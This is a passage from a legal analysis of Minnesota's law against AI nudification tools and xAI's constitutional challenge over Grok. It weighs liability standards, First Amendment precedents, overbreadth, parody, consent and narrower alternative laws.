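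The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability further on March 25, 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers whom they accused of piracy. The Court held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Justice Thomas wrote that holding Cox liable merely for not cutting those customers off would go beyond the Court's precedents, as quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). All nine justices sided with Cox, although Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result, according to SCOTUSblog's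 *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Minnesota's brief, filed less than five months later, does not mention *Cox* in its discussion of *Grokster*.

Neither decision prevents Minnesota from choosing a stricter rule. The justices were deciding who is liable under copyright law, not setting a constitutional minimum, and a state legislature may write different rules for a different harm. xAI is also more involved in what its users do than Cox was, because Grok makes the picture, while Cox carried data between its customers and the rest of the internet. But if a state cites *Grokster* for the dangers of a widely shared tool, a challenger can reply that the Supreme Court responded to those dangers with a rule based on intent.

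### A filter that stops 99.9% of forbidden requests

An invented example shows what each rule would mean in practice. Suppose an AI company receives a million requests to edit pictures in a year, and 20,000 of them ask for something the nudification law forbids. The company's filter stops 99.9% of those 20,000, so 20 images get through. At the maximum penalty, with one violation per image, the company could owe

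20 × $500,000 = $10 million.

Now suppose the 20 images got through for different reasons. Ten used new phrasings that no filter on the market would have caught. Five used a trick that a researcher had described in an email to the company, but nobody read the email. Three used a second trick that a manager knew was dangerous but left unfixed. The last two came from an account that a victim had reported. An employee had confirmed that its owner was making fake nudes of her, and the company let him continue.

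| Rule | Images for which the company is liable | Maximum penalty | What the company would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | All 20 | $10 million | Tighten the filter until it blocks many lawful edits, or withdraw the tool |
| Negligence | 10: the unread email, the unfixed trick and the reported account | $5 million | Match the best filters in the industry, read its mail and keep records |
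| Recklessness | 5: the unfixed trick and the reported account | $2.5 million | Fix the flaws it knows about |
| Knowledge | 2: the reported account | $1 million | Act on specific complaints and do little else |

A defender of strict liability could argue that the company still benefits from having a filter, because without one all 20,000 images would get through and the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. The company pays in proportion to the number of people its product injures, and its care does nothing to lessen their injuries. Strict liability also gives it a reason to invent better filters, while under negligence it could stop improving them once it had matched its competitors.

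The problem is that the filter also blocks lawful requests. Suppose it blocks 1% of the other 980,000 requests, all of them lawful, or 9,800. A stricter filter might let only two forbidden images through but block 5% of the lawful requests, or 49,000. It would prevent 18 more fake nudes and block 39,200 more lawful edits. It would also reduce the maximum penalty by $9 million, or about $230 for each additional lawful edit blocked. No company earns close to that from one picture, so it would choose the stricter filter.

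A court would probably impose less than the maximum, but the penalty would have to be very small to change the company's decision. If a lawful edit is worth five cents to the company, blocking 39,200 edits costs it $1,960. It would still prefer the stricter filter if it expected to pay more than about $109 for each forbidden image. Users may value the lost edits at far more than five cents, but the company has no reason to consider that. Similarly, if the owner of Smith's shop had declined to stock a book, he would have lost only one sale, while the public lost access to the book.

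A legislature could reasonably decide that sparing 18 people what happened to Molly Kelley is worth losing 39,200 holiday edits and jokes, but *Smith* and *Webster* limit how it may pursue that goal when the edits are protected speech. Under a strict-liability rule, a company will keep tightening its filter as long as that saves it money, even when the next adjustment would block a hundred thousand lawful pictures to stop one fake nude.

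A knowledge requirement has the opposite defect, because it can reward a company for not finding out about violations. The company's systems deliver images in seconds, so no employee normally knows about a particular picture until afterward. In the example, a company that never investigated the victim's complaint might owe nothing, while one that counted violations as carefully as xAI did would be creating evidence for the attorney general. A recklessness standard creates some of the same incentive, since a manager who never hears about a trick cannot consciously disregard it. Strict liability does not reward ignorance in this way, which is probably the best argument for Minnesota's choice.

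A negligence standard avoids most of this problem, because a careful company would read the complaints it receives. In *Smith*, Brennan left open whether a state could require a bookseller to investigate further or explain why he had not. Minnesota could similarly require AI companies to test their filters, investigate complaints and repair the flaws they find. In the example, the company would be liable under that duty for 10 of the 20 images, and it could prevent all 10 without blocking more lawful edits than its careful competitors do.

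## Whether the nudification law restricts too much lawful speech

A negligence standard would address only part of xAI's complaint. Even a careful company would have to refuse an adult who asked for a picture of herself in a swimsuit, because the nudification law bars automatic tools from making that picture at all. xAI argues that the law blocks so much lawful speech of this kind that a court should strike it down. xAI's chances of winning this argument depend partly on whether the court applies strict or intermediate scrutiny.

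### Whether the law depends on what a picture shows

In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a small church in Arizona challenged a town's rules on outdoor signs. A sign directing people to a church service could be no larger than six square feet and had to come down within an hour after the service. Political signs could be much larger and stay up for months. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the rules depended on what a sign said, even though the town had nothing against churches. xAI argues that the same reasoning applies to Minnesota's law, because whether the law covers one of Grok's edits depends on which body parts the result shows.

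Minnesota relies on *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin allowed digital displays on signs at a business's own premises but not on billboards advertising something elsewhere. An appeals court thought these rules were content-based because an inspector had to read a sign to know which rule applied, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes the Court's remark that restrictions "may require some evaluation of the speech" and still be content-neutral.

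The words on an Austin billboard mattered only because they showed where the advertised business was. A bakery could run the same advertisement on a digital sign above its own door. Minnesota's law has two conditions, an automatic tool and an intimate part. The state might argue that a picture of a shirtless senator is legal if somebody makes it by hand in Photoshop, which suggests that the law is about a method. The first condition does concern the method, but because of the second, the legality of a picture made by Grok still depends on what it shows.

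Some of the precedents the state relies on also weaken its position. *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) concerned a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics. The Supreme Court called the law content-neutral because people violated it by standing inside that zone, regardless of what they said. The Court added that the law would have been content-based if officials had to examine a speaker's message to find a violation. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law on sexually explicit cable channels because the law singled out that kind of programming.

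The state also relies on cases about "secondary effects". A city may restrict where adult theaters operate because of the crime around them, and courts often treat such a rule as content-neutral because the crime has little to do with the films. Molly Kelley's injury, by contrast, came directly from what the pictures showed. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), another case Minnesota cites, the Supreme Court said the emotional impact of speech on its audience is not a secondary effect. Kelley was the subject of the pictures rather than their intended audience, but her injury is hard to describe without describing what they showed.

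Minnesota could cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Texas law differs, though, because adults could still see everything after proving their age, while under Minnesota's law nothing an adult could prove would make Grok's picture of her legal.

xAI therefore has the better argument for strict scrutiny, but the choice of test may not decide the case. Massachusetts lost *McCullen* under intermediate scrutiny because it had not seriously tried measures that would burden less speech. And laws against sexual images have survived strict scrutiny, including in Minnesota's highest court.

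### Images with little or no protection

Sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, mainly because making them involves abusing a child. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI-generated images, which can be made without such abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, including images made entirely by computer. No child had taken part in making them, and the Court said they could be illegal if obscene, but not merely for resembling illegal material.

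The nudification law does not cover wholly invented children, because it applies only to images of an identifiable person. But *Ashcroft* also rejected the federal government's argument that realistic virtual images made it harder to prosecute people with real ones. The Court answered that a government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Minnesota makes a similar argument when it defends its ban on lawful pictures partly by pointing to the "explosive amounts" of child sexual abuse material that the same technology produces.

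*Ashcroft* did not decide what happens when someone alters an innocent photo of a real child. The Eighth Circuit considered a similar problem in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), where the defendant had put his young half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex and sent it over Facebook. Because no child had been abused to make the picture, the court did not treat it as automatically unprotected. It applied strict scrutiny and upheld the conviction because the girl was real and prohibiting the picture's distribution was the least restrictive way to protect her. The decision binds the panel that will hear xAI's appeal, and it strongly supports Minnesota in cases where a user uploads a classmate's school photo. But Anderson had distributed his picture, so the case does not settle whether a state may ban one that only its maker sees.

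Obscenity is also unprotected, but the category is smaller than many people assume. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if all of the following are true:

- an average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex;
- it shows sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way;
- it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

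In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court said that nudity alone does not make a film obscene. A fake video of a colleague having sex might be obscene, but a fake photo of her standing naked in her kitchen probably would not be.

The kitchen photo is closer to the images in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Michael Casillas got into his former girlfriend's online accounts, found a video of her having sex with another man, sent it to dozens of people and posted it online. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing such images without consent, largely because of the law's limits. Prosecutors must show that the defendant shared the image intentionally, and that he knew or should have known that the person had not consented and had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The law also has exceptions, including one for matters of public interest. *Casillas* therefore supports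 Minnesota's goal more than it supports the nudification law, which has no equivalent limits.

None of these cases covers a realistic picture of an office worker in a bikini, made from her staff photo without her permission. Such a picture is not obscene, and the law in *Casillas* does not apply to a person in swimwear. A court might still let the state restrict such pictures because they can be degrading and are often a form of harassment, but Minnesota would be asking it to go further than these cases do.

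### How to count a law's lawful and unlawful uses

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court described how a judge should consider a facial challenge under the First Amendment. The judge first identifies all the actors and activities the law covers, then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment and compares them with the rest. The lower courts in *Moody* had focused on how Florida's and Texas's laws would affect Facebook's main feed and YouTube's homepage. Justice Kagan asked whether the laws also reached private messages, payment apps and ride-sharing services.

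A similar list for the nudification law might look like this. Each row concerns a realistic picture made with an automatic tool.

| What the picture shows | Likely status under the First Amendment | Evidence of how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| A real child in a sexual image | The state may ban it | xAI's 70,000 reports in 2026, which may include other material |
| A nude adult who did not consent, shared with others | The state may usually ban it | Testimony from victims; general research on deepfakes |
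| A nude adult who did not consent, seen only by the user | Disputed | About 80 women in Kelley's case |
| An adult in swimwear who did not consent | Often protected, but unsettled | Probably very common on Grok |
| An adult who did consent | Protected unless obscene | No figures |
| A politician in a satirical scene | Protected | A few examples from xAI and its supporters |

The comparison could depend on the fourth row. In an invented example, the law covers 10,000 pictures made in a year: 5,000 nonconsensual nudes, 4,000 nonconsensual swimwear pictures, and 1,000 pictures that are satire or show consenting adults. If the state may ban the swimwear pictures, the law is valid for 9,000 pictures and invalid for 1,000. If it may not, the law is valid for 5,000 and invalid for 5,000.

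Even then, it is unclear whether xAI would win. The traditional test requires a "substantial" number of invalid applications relative to the valid ones, and half would seem to satisfy it. But the Supreme Court has more recently written of a "lopsided ratio", which suggests a stricter test. Minnesota goes further in parts of its brief, implying that the invalid applications must outweigh the valid ones.

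The law also covers dedicated undressing apps, which helps Minnesota's case. RAINN told legislators that more than 24 million people used such apps in one month, and that 16 nudification websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Fewer than half of the apps in one study asked whether the person in the photo had consented. If a court counts pictures from those services, Grok's swimsuit selfies make up a smaller share of the total. xAI's as-applied claim avoids this problem because it concerns only the company's own product, but Minnesota says the claim is premature.

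### Why both sides need better evidence

xAI says that Grok makes "many" lawful pictures, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office objected in July that the company gave no figures. By contrast, the company did count its suspended accounts, its 70,000 reports about child exploitation and 244 arrests, which gives the state numbers for its side of the comparison. Because the challenger carries the burden in a facial challenge, xAI's lack of figures on lawful pictures could be enough for it to lose. The state quotes an appeals court's dismissal of some similar hypotheticals as "highly particularized yet underdeveloped examples".

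The company needs to count lawful pictures that the law forbids. Its dinosaur coloring pages don't count because the law allows them. The company could take a random sample of the editing requests that Grok has refused in Minnesota since August and have reviewers sort them by content. The reviewers could recognize swimwear and well-known politicians, but often could not tell whether the person in a photo had consented.

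The 70,000 reports are not a count of violations either. The figures, as the state quotes them, do not separate images that Grok generated from illegal ones that users uploaded, or pictures of real children from pictures of invented ones. They also do not cover adults. The general research on deepfakes is limited too, because studies of pictures posted online tend to miss those that people make of themselves and keep private.

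Minnesota needs its own evidence because a government must justify a speech restriction when a court applies heightened scrutiny. The state claims in its August brief that nudification technology has hardly "any legitimate applications". That is plausible for an app built to undress people, but less so for a general image editor under a definition that includes the inner thigh.

### Body parts that people show in public

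xAI's objection that the law covers pictures containing no nudity is probably its best. The state's reply about exposure that people did not choose depends on the words "in a particular image", which its brief adds. A photo of someone who goes topless in public does not violate the law, the state says, because that person chose to be seen. But an Olympic swimmer may have appeared on television in swimwear a hundred times, and if a user uploads a photo of him in a suit and asks Grok for the swimming trunks, the law treats the result as an exposure he did not choose. The definition compares the new picture with one original, not with what the person normally shows in public.

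The state's answer reflects a real interest. A convincing fake picture of a teenager in underwear can hurt her when classmates pass it around, even if it contains no nudity. Many of the Grok images that caused the outcry in January were of this kind. But the law does not require a picture to be sexual, degrading or unwanted, and showing a man's inner thigh in running shorts is enough for it to apply. xAI can cite the narrower definition in the 2025 bill as proof that a less restrictive law was possible.

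### Whether the realism test exempts parody

In a July brief, the state wrote that the law "implicitly exempts" parody and satire. In an August brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote that the law "fully exempts" them. Both define parody as something nobody could reasonably take as fact.

That definition comes from cases such as *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had published a fake liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that no reasonable reader would think it described real events, and the Supreme Court held that Falwell could not recover damages for his distress. The nudification law's realism test applies only to the body part, so an obviously fictional picture of a shirtless governor could meet it if the chest looks real.

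A broader reading is possible, because someone who realizes that the moose picture is fake may conclude that the chest is fake too, and so would not believe that it belongs to the governor. But that reading would also exempt many of the pictures the law was meant to stop. A man who asks for a nude of his colleague knows that the software made it, and if he keeps the picture to himself, he is the only viewer. If his knowledge counted, the picture would fail the realism test and the company would not be liable.

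The test must therefore concern a hypothetical viewer who doesn't know where the picture came from or that the user meant it as a joke.

The law probably exempts parody in which the body itself is unbelievable, such as a mayor with a marble chest, and, after *Kohls*, a picture with a label built into it. It does not exempt parody in general. xAI could not safely rely on the state's broader claim, because a politician who sued for damages would not be bound by the attorney general's brief.

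### Consent and other ways to make a picture

On both consent and satire, the state replies that people can use a camera or Photoshop instead. Laws that leave people other ways to express themselves are easier to defend, particularly under intermediate scrutiny.

However, the alternatives have to be adequate. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), a suburb of St. Louis had banned most signs at people's homes, and a resident wanted to put a small antiwar sign in her window. The city said she could use letters, leaflets or newspaper advertisements. The Supreme Court ruled for her, partly because a sign at home is unusually cheap and convenient. Minnesota stresses that Grok requires no money, skill or special software. Those features make Grok easy to abuse but also useful to someone who has an idea for a political cartoon and can't draw.

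A camera can replace a nudification tool for a person who wants an ordinary nude photo of herself, but not for a cancer patient who wants to see how her chest might look after reconstruction, or for a man deciding whether to get a large tattoo on his thigh.

Minnesota could argue, more practically, that companies cannot tell who has consented. A consent checkbox would not have stopped the man who targeted Kelley. But a service could require a live selfie that matches the uploaded photo, to limit users to pictures of themselves. These checks would sometimes fail and would require users to give a company a scan of their face, but they are still a reason to doubt that the state needs to ban every consensual picture to prevent nonconsensual ones.

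### Pictures that nobody else sees

xAI has conceded the state's interest only in the "dissemination" of fake nudes, not in pictures that a user makes and shows nobody. When Judge Frank refused the injunction, he treated the company as not disputing the state's interest in curbing the "generation" of the images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. That is a larger concession than xAI seems to have made, and it covers the very point that separates this law from older ones.

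The Constitution gives some protection to a person's privacy at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films in his house. But two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, it let the government prosecute a man who mailed obscene material to willing adults, reasoning that the right to keep such material at home did not include a right to supply it. The nudification law applies to the supplier, so *Stanley* gives xAI little help with obscene images.

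Minnesota can also compare making a secret fake nude to filming with a hidden camera. State law already punishes people who secretly film someone undressing, even if the victim never finds out, because the filming itself wrongs the victim. The comparison is imperfect, since a hidden camera records the victim's actual body and an image generator invents one. A man who draws his neighbor nude from imagination also invents her body, and few people would want the police involved if he kept the drawing private. A realistic picture is worse than a drawing, partly because it can deceive anyone who later sees it and can spread in seconds. That makes it reasonable for the law to apply when the image is created, though much of the harm comes from the risk that it will be shared later.

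### Removing images or preventing them

Under strict scrutiny, Minnesota must show that no less restrictive measure would be at least as effective. xAI proposed relying on existing laws, chiefly the state's 2023 ban on sharing sexual deepfakes and the federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them. Constantin reported that the Justice Department also mentioned the PROTECT Act, a 2003 law on child sexual abuse material. Mike Masnick, a critic of the Minnesota law quoted in Reason, made the related point that sexual images of children were already illegal under state and federal law.

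The state replies that these laws work only after the damage is done, and that criminal penalties require an identifiable offender whom Minnesota's courts can reach. A 48-hour removal deadline doesn't help victims who don't know the images exist. RAINN's material for legislators included an example from Mallory Jones. A man had turned her Instagram photos into deepfakes and posted them with her name on several pornography sites. She didn't know about them for more than seven months, during which they received hundreds of thousands of views each.

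Minnesota is less convincing when it cites xAI's own statistics as proof that the other laws have failed. The Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect only on May 19, 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*. The company's figures covered the year up to its July complaint, so most of them predate the duty. The 244 arrests could also show that criminal law is working. People still commit crimes after legislatures prohibit them, and that alone does not justify restricting lawful speech.

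Minnesota's legislature has also tried other measures. A law that took effect on the same day as the nudification law raised the maximum sentence to ten years for some threats to share private sexual images, if the threat contributed substantially to the victim's death or serious injury, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Criminal penalties increased for extortion using private sexual images*. The 2026 bill aimed at users made the crime depend on a lack of consent, according to track.mn's *SF5271*, a machine-written summary. Such a law would cover images that nobody shares, but the police would still have to find the user.

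The state is right that laws on sharing and removal leave a gap, and that a rule for toolmakers could fill it. This justifies regulating image generators, but it does not explain why the rule has to cover swimwear, consenting adults and satire. The most serious alternative to Minnesota's law is a narrower version that bans only nonconsensual nudes, because it would also apply before an image exists.

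Minnesota relies on *Playboy*, where the Supreme Court said that "targeted blocking" is less restrictive than banning. The state describes its law as targeted blocking because xAI can switch off one feature and leave the rest of Grok alone. But in *Playboy*, the phrase meant that a cable company would block a channel for households that asked, while others could keep watching. Minnesota's law blocks the feature for everyone in the state, including people who want to use it lawfully.

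### What a narrower law could contain

The legislature could return to the 2025 bill's shorter list of body parts, but the law would then no longer cover most of the bikini and underwear pictures that made Grok notorious. As a compromise, the law could cover those pictures only if they were sexual and the person shown had not consented. People would argue over what counts as sexual, but courts already decide this in other areas of law.

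Wording from the Take It Down Act could address some of the other problems. The Act's ban on publishing fake intimate images of adults applies only if the person did not consent and had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and if the picture is not a matter of public concern. The image must also be indistinguishable from an authentic one to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. Both the moose and the governor's chest would meet that test. Congress wrote these conditions for people who publish images, and an automatic system would sometimes misjudge whether a picture concerns politics or whether someone has worn a swimsuit in public. A duty to take reasonable care would protect companies from liability for such honest mistakes.

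Minnesota could still ban any service designed or marketed to nudify real people without their consent, while requiring general image editors to have working safeguards. The state's brief cites decisions upholding bans on advertising drug paraphernalia, and one of those bans similarly covered objects "designed or intended for use" with drugs. A shop that sells ordinary spoons does not break such a law, even though a spoon can be used to prepare heroin. Texas already makes liability depend partly on what the operator knew, according to the Free Speech Center.

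A law like this would be easier to defend under either level of scrutiny. It would also be harder to enforce, because the attorney general would have to prove facts about consent, design or safeguards that are irrelevant under the present law. The women who testified for HF 1606 wanted the pictures never to exist, and more of those pictures would exist under a narrower law. But the narrower law would still apply to a service that turned Kelley's photos into pornography, and xAI would have far fewer lawful pictures to cite in the comparison that *Moody* requires.
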